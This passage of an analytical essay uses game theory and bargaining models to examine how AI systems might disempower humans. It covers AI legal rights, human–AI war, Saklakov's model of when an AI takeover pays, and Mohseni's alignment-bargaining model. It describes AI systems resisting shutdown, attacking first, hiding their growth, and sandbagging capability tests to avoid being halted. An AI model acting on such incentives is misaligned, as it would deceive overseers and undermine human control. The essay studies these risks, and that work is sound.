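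Some of the sponsors' reasons are plainly about status. An Ohio sponsor argues that only humans are made in the image of God. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentions people trying to marry AI companions. But Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he also wants to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for accidents. That concern is about accountability and doesn't depend on how AI ranks relative to humans.

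Delaware, by contrast, is considering a draft law that would create a type of company with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager, though nobody has yet introduced it in the legislature, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* explains that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits. The company's single member, either a person or another company, would not be liable for its debts except in cases such as fraud or a failure to provide enough capital. Businesses would have 30 months to apply to join the trial.

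Hoel and Aguirre fear that almost any rights for AI, including the right to run companies without humans, would lead step by step to human disempowerment. The history of corporations partly supports this fear. American corporations have owned property for centuries without gaining the vote, but since 2010 they have been allowed to spend unlimited sums on independent political campaigning. AI Frontiers' commentary accepts that AI systems could use legal rights to gather wealth and power, but it opposes broad bans because some form of legal status, perhaps with property that courts could seize, might give advanced agents a reason to obey the law.

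The effect on humans depends on which right AI systems are given. An AI system owning a shop would not make anyone else's ownership less valid, but each new voter reduces the weight of existing votes. In a town with 10,000 voters, giving the vote to 10,000 copies of a model would halve the weight of every human vote, and the model's owner might control all the new ones. No state is close to doing this. The Delaware draft is more relevant for now, because it would give an AI agent practical authority over money and staff without anyone having to decide that it deserves respect.

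### Losing status but not resources

People could keep their homes, incomes and votes but come to see AI systems as wiser, funnier and better company than one another. Many would find this painful, and human culture might flourish while having less and less influence. But people could still tax AI companies, change the law and switch systems off, just as professional chess players still run their own federation after decades of being weaker than computers.

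However, low status can make resources less secure. Tokugawa Japan officially ranked merchants below samurai, farmers and artisans, although many samurai owed them money. The Yodoya, one of the richest merchant houses in Osaka, had no say over the rules that protected its wealth, and in 1705 the government confiscated its fortune on the grounds that the family lived too lavishly for its rank.

People could give up that kind of influence voluntarily, by deferring to AI systems on more and more decisions because the systems are usually right. If the slogan experiment generalizes, some people might also stop contributing because their own efforts seem pointless. A city council that always accepts an AI system's budget can still legally reject it, but after twenty years its members may no longer know how to write one themselves.

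## When competition turns into conflict

People could lose jobs, land and esteem to AI systems without anyone using force. Since fighting is destructive, rivals usually do better by making a deal. Suppose AI systems had a 40% chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy a quarter of everything the two sides own. The AI systems could expect 40% of the remaining three quarters, or 30% of the original total, and humans could expect 45%. A deal that gave the AI systems more than 30% and humans more than 45% would be better for both than a war. The deal may be unfair, since the stronger side gets more, but such a deal exists whenever war would be destructive and the two sides agree on the odds.

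### Why rational parties sometimes fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why even rational states might fight: private information and commitment problems.

Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate both, because a side that looks strong gets a better deal. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning the war above, each expects to get 52.5% of the total by fighting, and no deal can give both that much.

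A side may also risk a war knowingly. Suppose humans think there is a one in four chance that the AI systems are strong and would win 70% of the time, and that weak systems would win only 30% of the time. An offer of 53% would satisfy even strong systems and leave humans with 47%. An offer of 23% would satisfy only weak ones, but it would leave humans with about 63% on average, even allowing for the chance of war, so humans would do better to make the low offer.

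A commitment problem arises when a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Its rival may attack now because it expects worse terms later, even if it knows exactly how strong the growing party is.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information often explains wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength well. If ignorance were the only cause of war, a state that knew what would satisfy its rival would always concede it. But in 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

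Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem. A declining state may attack a rising one while it still can. If striking first brings a big advantage, each side may attack because it can't trust the other to wait. States may also fight over something that would strengthen whoever held it, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because the side that gave it up would be weaker in the next dispute. Apart from these commitment problems, he adds, a state may go to war because it prefers one war to paying for deterrence forever. Humans who had to monitor hostile AI systems permanently would face a similar choice.

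### Attacking before the other side grows stronger

Suppose there are two periods, today and tomorrow, with one unit of resources in each. If humans fight the AI systems today, they have an 80% chance of winning and keeping both units, but the war uses up 0.2 units whether they win or lose. They can therefore expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 units.

If humans wait, they can get at most the whole unit today. By tomorrow the AI systems are stronger and would win a war 90% of the time. They could expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from fighting, so they will not settle for less, and humans get at most 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3, and humans attack.

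The AI systems' expected payoff from war is 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2. If they could bind themselves to take nothing today and only 0.4 tomorrow, they would get twice as much as from war, and humans would get 1.6 instead of 1.4. But even if they sincerely promised this today, they could demand 0.7 tomorrow by threatening to fight, and they would be tempted to do so.

With these assumptions, humans attack if

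fall in their chance of winning > their chance of losing today + cost of war to both sides

Here the left side is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose only to 75%, the left side would be 0.55 and humans would wait. They would also wait if war caused each side a loss of 0.3. Slower growth in AI's power and larger losses from war therefore make peace more likely. But AI systems that expected an attack would have a reason to hide their growth or strike first.

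### Why peace may be harder with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argues that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI systems roughly as powerful as humans.

Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and such a war might be fought over access to computers and data instead of territory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in new situations, and they might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some humans may assume that AI will always be docile, put their own chance of winning near 100%, and see no reason to bargain. METR's finding that important AI capabilities are getting harder to measure supports the argument that each side's chance of winning is hard to estimate.

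However, humans can study AI systems in ways that no general can study an enemy, such as by running a copy of a model through thousands of simulated conflicts and comparing what it does. This helps only if the model shows its real abilities and intentions. The o3 experiments are a reason for caution, because that model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

The argument that shifts of power could cause conflict seems stronger. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps may be the most dangerous, because rivals can often adjust a bargain to gradual change. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI system would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself.

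Once a war starts, both sides usually still gain by limiting it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that expects it from its enemy. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies coordinate on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Sparing each other's cities works between countries because both have cities. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand in human cities.

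Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a clear boundary. That might help contain a war, but it would also give AI systems a base outside human control, which could cause the shift of power that makes war likely.

### A game in which both sides attack

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that existing law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose model shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The model cannot pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist, and anyone who might help the company becomes a threat to it. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, had already warned that an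 AI system might try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, humans and an AI. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
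|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

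The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. If an AI system's attack would probably fail, attacking peaceful humans might be worth much less than 3,000 to it. It would then prefer to leave them alone, although humans would still gain by attacking it. Most of today's systems are probably in this position.

Threatening to punish the AI for attacking would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

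### Why a right not to be shut down may not be enough

A law against shutting AI systems down without good reason would seem to remove their motive to fight. Humans could still make an AI system work for them nearly all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves humans 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so there is no war.

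But a small change in the numbers can make this impossible. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it obedient, and would need to keep at least 3,000 themselves to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. That adds up to 4,000, more than there is to share.

The right also lacks credibility. Everything it gives the AI comes from humans, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it, especially if they fear that the AI is growing stronger. An AI system that expected them to withdraw it would have the same reason to attack as before.

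### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI system might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate the computing time, and the right to sue so that nobody could get better terms by threatening to destroy the system.

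Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000, but the two sides can trade many times and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. Trade makes both sides richer, so humans have less reason to withdraw these rights than a right that only makes them worse off. Trade also gives the AI something to lose, so the threat of a fine can deter it.

The value of trade depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But if each side values every trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade, which is easy to satisfy with thousands of trades a day and much harder with a few each year.

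Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. If future trade is worth 5,001, a side should cooperate only if it is at least 99.9% sure the other will. If future trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would build trust by showing that humans intend to trade.

Research on human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite findings that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and that Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Yet Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. And none of these cases involved a partner that was quickly learning to do everything the other side could do.

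Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AI systems. Humans can control weak ones without offering them anything. A system that could defeat humans with almost no losses or risk would have little to gain from a bargain. If the first candidates for rights were that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They think the range between these extremes is wide, because even a very capable system could lose a lot in a war, including resources that humans deliberately destroyed as they faced defeat.

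### Many AI systems and many humans

Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI as a single player in the two-player game by arguing that millions of copies of a model might share goals and act together. But copies can disagree, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, when some agents judged the activity unethical and left. According to *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a powerful, unified agent with no concern for humans would plausibly try to take control, but the outcome is hard to predict if the agent is less unified or cares somewhat about people.

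Divisions among AI systems could help or hurt humans. Systems that profit from trade with humans might help stop an attacker. But an agreement with one system would not bind the others, and a single system might be enough to start a war. Goldstein adds that AI systems could fight without a government, since loosely organised groups can wage guerrilla war.

Treating humans as one player may be even more misleading. A company that shuts down a model gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. In 2026, humans could presumably win the war in the two-period example fairly easily, largely by switching machines off. They haven't, partly because AI is useful and partly because a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals.

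States competing over advanced AI also face a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Other states might not trust that state to keep its promises afterwards, so they might attack first, even if no AI system was trying to start a conflict.

### Whether trade would make AI systems too strong

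An AI system that owned property could save its earnings and spend them on more computers, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI's ability to win a war matters less than whether it would gain more by winning than by continuing to trade. They would also make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and would deny it rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private.

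These conditions would be hard to enforce, because many resources have both peaceful and military uses. A data centre used to design vaccines could also be used to plan cyberattacks. Humans deciding whether to wait would also have to consider that the AI's growing wealth itself shifts power towards it.

The gains from trade can outweigh that shift, but only if the AI can't get them without humans. Suppose trade raises tomorrow's resources in the two-period example from 1 unit to 1.5, and a war would destroy the extra 0.5. The AI can still expect only 0.7 from fighting tomorrow, so humans could get up to 0.8 then. By waiting, they could get up to 1.8 in total, more than the 1.4 from attacking today. But if the AI could produce the whole 1.5 without humans, it could expect 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.15 from a war. Humans would get at most 0.35 tomorrow and 1.35 in total, so they would attack today.

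Salib and Goldstein accept that trade protects humans only while humans have something to sell. Like Smith, they think comparative advantage could keep human work useful for a long time if AI is short of chips, but not if it is short of energy. The protection could also fail before human work loses its value. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it, and therefore to attack before the other did. Repeated trade keeps the peace only if neither side can foresee when it will end. Even a lasting peace might leave humans with only a small share of the gains from trade.

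### When a takeover pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves trade out and asks what an AI system would gain by taking control. In his model, published in January 2026, the AI earns 1 unit of reward in each period that it keeps running. Humans may shut it down in any period, with a fixed probability. It can end that risk permanently by taking over, which costs it the current period's reward and a further one-off amount. The AI's gain from a takeover is:

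gain = value of running safely from the next period on − cost of the takeover − value of running under human control

Suppose the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period. Running safely from the next period on is worth 99 periods' reward to the AI, and running under human control is worth 50.25. The AI gains by taking over if the takeover uses up less than the difference, 48.75 periods' reward. This limit is very different for other shutdown risks.

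| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of staying under human control | Highest cost at which a takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | None, since even a free takeover loses 1 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 5% | 17 | 82 |

Human fear could therefore lead to more fear. If humans became more worried and raised the chance of shutdown from 1% to 5%, the AI would be willing to give up much more for a takeover, which would give humans more reason to worry. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI's gain is zero or more and both sides know it, because humans would try to shut the AI down first. If the gain is negative, peace is possible but still depends on each side trusting the other.

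In Saklakov's model, a fully credible right not to be shut down would always remove the AI's reason to attack. In Salib and Goldstein's model, even a credible right prevents war only with some payoffs. This is partly because Saklakov's AI only wants to keep running, and earns the same reward per period whether or not humans are in charge. Salib and Goldstein's AI also wants the resources that humans use, so protection from shutdown may not be enough to prevent an attack. A credible right might therefore be enough for an AI system that only wants to keep running, while one that wants more resources might also need a reason to trade.

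Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that a single AI faces united humans. The first assumption matters a great deal. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, with a 1% shutdown risk even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 51% chance of success. Good security could therefore prevent conflict even with an AI system that would like to take over.

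Saklakov puts more weight on alignment, which would make a takeover worse by the AI's own standards. Humans would also have to know that the AI was aligned, or they might attack it anyway. He notes that working out a complex system's incentives may take more computing power than anyone has.

Whether an AI gains by taking over also depends on how patient it is. In this model, an AI that values each period's reward at less than half of the previous one's never gains by taking over, however likely humans are to shut it down. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task would meet this condition. But companies want agents that can carry out long projects, so they have a commercial reason to build more patient ones.

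## Whether peaceful exchange would keep humans well off

Even if humans and AI systems avoid war, humans could end up worse off than if AI had never existed. Similarly, when someone hands a wallet to an armed robber, both of them prefer this to a shooting, but the victim would have been better off never meeting the robber.

Humans would refuse any deal worth less than their disagreement point, which is what they get if bargaining fails. But the disagreement point can be well below the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before advanced AI existed. Mohseni built his November 2026 model to find out when a peaceful deal would keep humans above that baseline.

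### Three hopes

Some people hope, as in Smith's argument from comparative advantage, that AI will keep needing humans. *AGI and war* points out that most of the value of production today goes to people, and much less to machines and natural resources. A powerful party that destroyed the people it traded with would therefore destroy most of what it wanted, though the post predicts that advanced AI will change this.

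Others expect AI to stay subordinate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks even very intelligent systems will be subservient, because humans will set their goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies on laws that humans and AI systems both accept.

A third hope is that AI will care about people. Hinton has said that AI will replace people unless it feels something like a mother's concern for them. Mohseni asks whether usefulness, obedience or law could substitute for such care.

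### How the model works

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The human payoff depends on the share humans get and on how productive resources are in their hands:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−productivity × human share)

Each extra bit of resources therefore helps humans less than the one before. Before AI, humans hold all resources and their productivity is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans can match that baseline with a fifth of all resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

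The AI has a goal of its own. Its output towards that goal is its capability multiplied by the share of resources it keeps, provided that humans get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get less, the AI's output drops to a fraction of that amount, called its independence. An AI with an independence of 0.3 could produce 30% of its full output without humans.

The AI may also care about humans to some degree, which the model calls its alignment:

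AI payoff = (1 − alignment) × goal output + alignment × human payoff

If bargaining fails, humans lose some fraction of their baseline, perhaps in a war or because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If they lose half, their disagreement point is about 0.32.

### What humans can get by being useful

An AI with an alignment of 0 pays humans only for what they contribute. If its independence is 0.5, it would lose half its output without them, so it would give up as much as half of the resources to keep their help. Any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 then leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. If its independence is 0.9, it will pay at most a tenth. The human payoff is then 0.39, less than two thirds of the baseline. In general, exchange can leave humans better off than before AI only if

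share humans need < 1 − independence

Humans who need a fifth of all resources can therefore rely on exchange only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. This limit is lower if sustaining human labour and institutions takes more than a fifth of all resources.

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI produces more with human help and more without it, in the same proportion. Comparative advantage may ensure that humans always add something to the AI's output, but the condition still applies. If humans add only 5%, the AI will not give them 20% of the resources in return.

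Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Mohseni assumes that the two sides agree on the division that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. The number p is the AI's bargaining power, which reflects advantages such as patience and speed. The table shows the results for an AI with an independence of 0.5, if humans would lose half their baseline in a breakdown.

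| AI's bargaining power | Share humans get | Human payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 11% higher |
| 0.85 | 13% | 23% lower |
| Close to 1 | 8% | 50% lower |

Human help is worth as much to the AI in the last row as in the first. Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62% of them, there was a share that would benefit both sides, but bargaining without alignment reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

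Humans can also have leverage through the damage they could do. An AI that did not need them might still leave them a fifth of the resources if a breakdown of peace would reduce its output by more than a fifth. The ability to wreck 30 data centres is a serious threat to an AI that has 100, but not to one that has 1,000. Mohseni assumes this leverage shrinks as AI grows. It might not, because if humans could cut the power to every data centre at once, the AI would lose the same fraction of its output however many it had. But an AI restrained only by such a threat would be better off without humans, and would have a reason to disarm them.

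### Whether AI would stop needing humans

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but does not derive this from the model. To be independent of humans, AI would need to be able to do all human work, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. The fifteen AI-run businesses that lost money in November 2026 suggest that AI is still a long way from this, though they are a poor measure of independence. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI's dependence on humans may never end.

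Humans may also need a smaller share of resources as technology improves. If their resources became 50 times as productive, they could match the baseline with 2% of the total. Exchange could then work until the AI's independence reached 0.98, provided that 2% was also enough to sustain human labour and institutions. So whether exchange lasts depends on whether the AI's independence rises faster than human needs fall.

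### How much an independent AI would have to care

At full independence, everything an AI leaves to humans is a loss to its own goal. If its capability is 10, leaving them a fifth of the resources costs it 10 × 0.2 = 2 units of goal output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if

alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 2

which requires an alignment above 0.76.

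| AI's capability | Least alignment if human productivity stays at 5 | Least alignment if it rises in step with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.76 |

These figures are minimums for any way of dividing the gains. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the first two figures in the middle column rise to 0.84 and 0.98. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the units the model uses for the two payoffs, and no test of a real system could show that its alignment is 0.76.

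The exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that the required alignment approaches 1 if an extra unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. It fails for an AI with a goal it can fully achieve, such as keeping a warehouse at 18 degrees. It also fails in the last column of the table, where human needs shrink as fast as capability grows. Human needs can't keep shrinking forever, since people will always need food and somewhere to live. If human productivity stopped rising at 50 while capability went on to 1,000, the minimum alignment required would be back at 0.97.

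The AI also has to care about how people actually fare. Suppose its alignment is 0.97, but half of its concern is for a satisfaction score that stays high whatever happens to people. It then bargains like an AI with an alignment of about 0.94, which is too low if its capability is 100 and human productivity is 5.

People may want the power to correct the AI as well as wealth. In a version of the model where they value control as much as consumption and the AI has all the bargaining power, even an AI with a limited goal must be partly aligned to accept full human control. It needs an alignment of at least 0.17 if that control would lead to a correction 10% of the time, and at least 0.64 if it would do so 90% of the time. Both figures assume that the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. Better oversight therefore requires a better-aligned AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting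 it.

### Mitochondria and horses

A mutualism is a relationship that benefits two species, and some very unequal ones have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe how those bacteria lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the host cell's nucleus. The host now makes most of the proteins that its mitochondria use.

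Cells keep even very reduced mitochondria as long as they need them for something. The mitochondria of *Entamoeba histolytica*, a human parasite, no longer produce energy, but they probably make compounds the parasite needs to form protective cysts. The one known organism to have lost its mitochondria completely is *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' guts. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that took over an essential job from the mitochondria.

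This supports Mohseni's claim that exchange lasts only as long as dependence does. Karnkowska and Hampl stress that such losses are extremely rare, which also suggests that the last bit of dependence can be very hard to remove. But a company that wants to replace its last human workers can work toward that goal deliberately, which evolution cannot do.

Horses lost their usefulness much faster. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*, and tractors let farmers use that land for other things. Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that, of the animals that left farms, slaughterhouses killed 6% for animal food in 1940 and about 40% between 1948 and 1958. Most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

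Horse numbers then recovered. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) puts the number at 9.2 million in 2003, compared with about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, though the two counts used different methods. The new horses were mostly companions and riding animals, so in Mohseni's terms, care had replaced exchange. This change came too late for the horses of the 1950s, and it didn't give later horses control over their lives. The National Park Service, for example, gives contraceptive injections to wild horses on Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, to keep the herd at 150 adults.

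### Stopping while humans still can

Humans who expect a bad deal later could stop AI development now. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first period, humans can keep the existing arrangement or bargain again after letting a more capable AI develop.

In one of his examples, a fairly well-aligned AI leaves humans all the resources in the first period, which gives them a payoff of 0.95. In the second period, humans would need only 30% of the resources to do as well. The AI could keep the other 70% and achieve far more than if humans stopped it. But a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power and an alignment of 0.8 would leave humans only about 1%. Humans therefore stop it, although both sides would gain if it could make a binding promise to leave them a little over 30%.

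More alignment does not always prevent humans from stopping an AI that could have made both sides better off. Mohseni tried many combinations of independence and bargaining power for the second period, and this happened in 65% of cases when the AI's alignment was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8. A partly aligned AI gives humans a better deal at first, so they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995.

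A binding promise would help, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. Its terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when it was made, so humans would probably get a better promise if they asked early. The model understates how hard stopping would be because it treats humans as a single party. In practice, rival companies and countries would all have to stop.

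Humans also have to know when to stop. Suppose they shut down any AI that scores above some level on capability tests. If continuing is worth 100 to a highly capable AI and evaluators catch 60% of attempts to hide abilities, hiding is worth 40 to it on average. Performing honestly is worth nothing, because it leads to shutdown. The AI therefore hides its abilities if the other disadvantages of hiding add up to less than 40.

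An aligned AI has the same incentive to underperform deliberately, and perhaps a stronger one if it expects to do people a lot of good. So deliberate underperformance is not evidence of bad intentions, and a low score is poor evidence of low ability. This result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare, because otherwise humans would not trust low scores at all. Mohseni concludes that a rule for halting AI should not depend on capability alone. A rule that spared capable, aligned systems would give them a reason to show what they can do, but it would need a reliable test of alignment.

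### More than one AI

Most of the model treats AI as a single party. In practice, several AI systems might compete for human help and offer more for it. But none would offer more than the help was worth, so at an independence of 0.9 humans would still get at most a tenth of the resources. People would also compete with one another to supply the help, which would reduce what they received for it.

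If several AI systems care about people, each benefits when another supports humans, so each would rather leave that support to the others. Systems that support humans may also grow more slowly. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One keeps everything it produces and grows by 10% a year. The other gives humans 40% of what it produces, which is a fifth of the two systems' total output, and grows by 6%. After 30 years, the second system has about a quarter of the combined resources, and the human share of output has fallen from a fifth to about a tenth.

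Mohseni proves a more general version of this. If systems grow in proportion to what they keep, a single insufficiently aligned system will eventually reduce the human share to the baseline or below. One well-aligned AI would therefore not be enough to protect people unless it or someone else could restrain the others.

### Whether AI would leave humans alone

An AI that does not need humans may also have no reason to harm them. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as human influence declined, AI systems would find it easier to harm humans but would have less to gain by it. He compares humans in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

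Barnett considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people often harm just by clearing a forest. He replies that humans can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. AI systems might also adopt a norm of protecting less capable agents, because any of them could one day be less capable than others. Even in less than ideal cases, he expects people to get something like a comfortable retirement.

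Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that a norm needs someone to enforce it. He roughly estimates that 99% of people care about following their society's norms and will punish the few who do not. He sees no reason to expect this of unaligned AI systems. He also thinks that many bargains with such systems would amount to extortion. An AI could demand money for not starting a pandemic, and people would be better off paying, but it could come back five minutes later and demand far more.

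In Mohseni's model, Barnett is right if humans would lose nothing when bargaining with the AI broke down. Their disagreement point, which is what they get without a deal, would then equal their baseline, so they would keep what they had even if the AI had no use for them. But they would lose something if the AI wanted their land or energy, whether or not it bore them any ill will. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land this way, to farmers and herders who simply had other uses for it.

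*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* also expects AI systems to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, partly because groups with conflicting goals have often coexisted without catastrophe. This history is some evidence against human extinction, but people can lose a great deal without a catastrophe.

Humans could do very well with a tiny share of the economy. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett describes a world in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living. In Mohseni's model, 1% of the resources is enough to match the baseline if AI makes those resources 100 times as productive. Growth therefore reduces the share of resources needed to support humans, but it doesn't give an AI that doesn't care about them a reason to support them.

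### Relying on law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI systems will share human values. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they depend most on the locals respecting property, and much less on the locals sharing their values. He argues that people could live comfortably on what they owned if AI systems used the same law with humans as among themselves.

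Property law seems most likely to protect humans if there are many AI systems and they rely on it in dealing with one another. Seizing human property might then make every AI system's own property less secure. But powerful groups have often respected their own members' property and not that of outsiders. In the 1830s, American courts protected settlers' land titles while the government drove the Cherokee from their land. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but the Cherokee were still removed.

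Courts can sometimes protect people with very little power. In 1997 and 2002, Botswana's government moved most of the remaining San, a people who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering, out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The High Court ruled in 2006 that the 2002 removals were unlawful, and some San went back. But the court also held that the government did not have to restore the services it had provided there, including water.

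Mohseni's main objection to Hanson is about enforcement. If humans can no longer impose serious penalties on AI systems, then either another AI must enforce the law, in which case humans are safe only if that AI cares about them, or the law must be built into the systems themselves, which is a form of alignment.

If AI instead remains an obedient tool, as LeCun expects, the rest of humanity bargains with the people who control it. Alignment in the model then means how much those people care about everyone else.

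## Political power when rulers need fewer people

Rulers have always needed taxpayers to fund the state, workers to keep the country running and soldiers to fight for it, and any of these people can refuse. Many historians and political scientists trace ordinary people's political power to this dependence.

Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Its members used the opportunity to limit his powers. In April 1893, Belgian workers went on strike after parliament rejected votes for all men. Within about a week, parliament accepted a version that gave extra votes to richer and better-educated men. Many of the men fighting for Britain in the First World War could not vote until 1918, when Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies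 tend to become more equal as a larger share of their people serve in war.

Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from people's work, and a general strike would stop half of that work. The strike would cost the government 40, so it would rather accept a reform that costs it 30. If AI companies supplied 90 of the 100, the same strike would cost only 5, and the government would lose less by ignoring the strike than by accepting the reform.

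But being needed does not always bring power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for nearly all their income, but they could use violence against anyone who refused to work. The Soviet Union needed tens of millions of soldiers and workers and was never a democracy. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse together and survive the response. Moral argument has also won rights. New Zealand's women gained the vote in 1893 through years of petitions, without a war or a general strike.

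The theory therefore explains only part of why people have political power, but losing that part everywhere at once could matter a great deal.

### Revenue without taxpayers, force without soldiers

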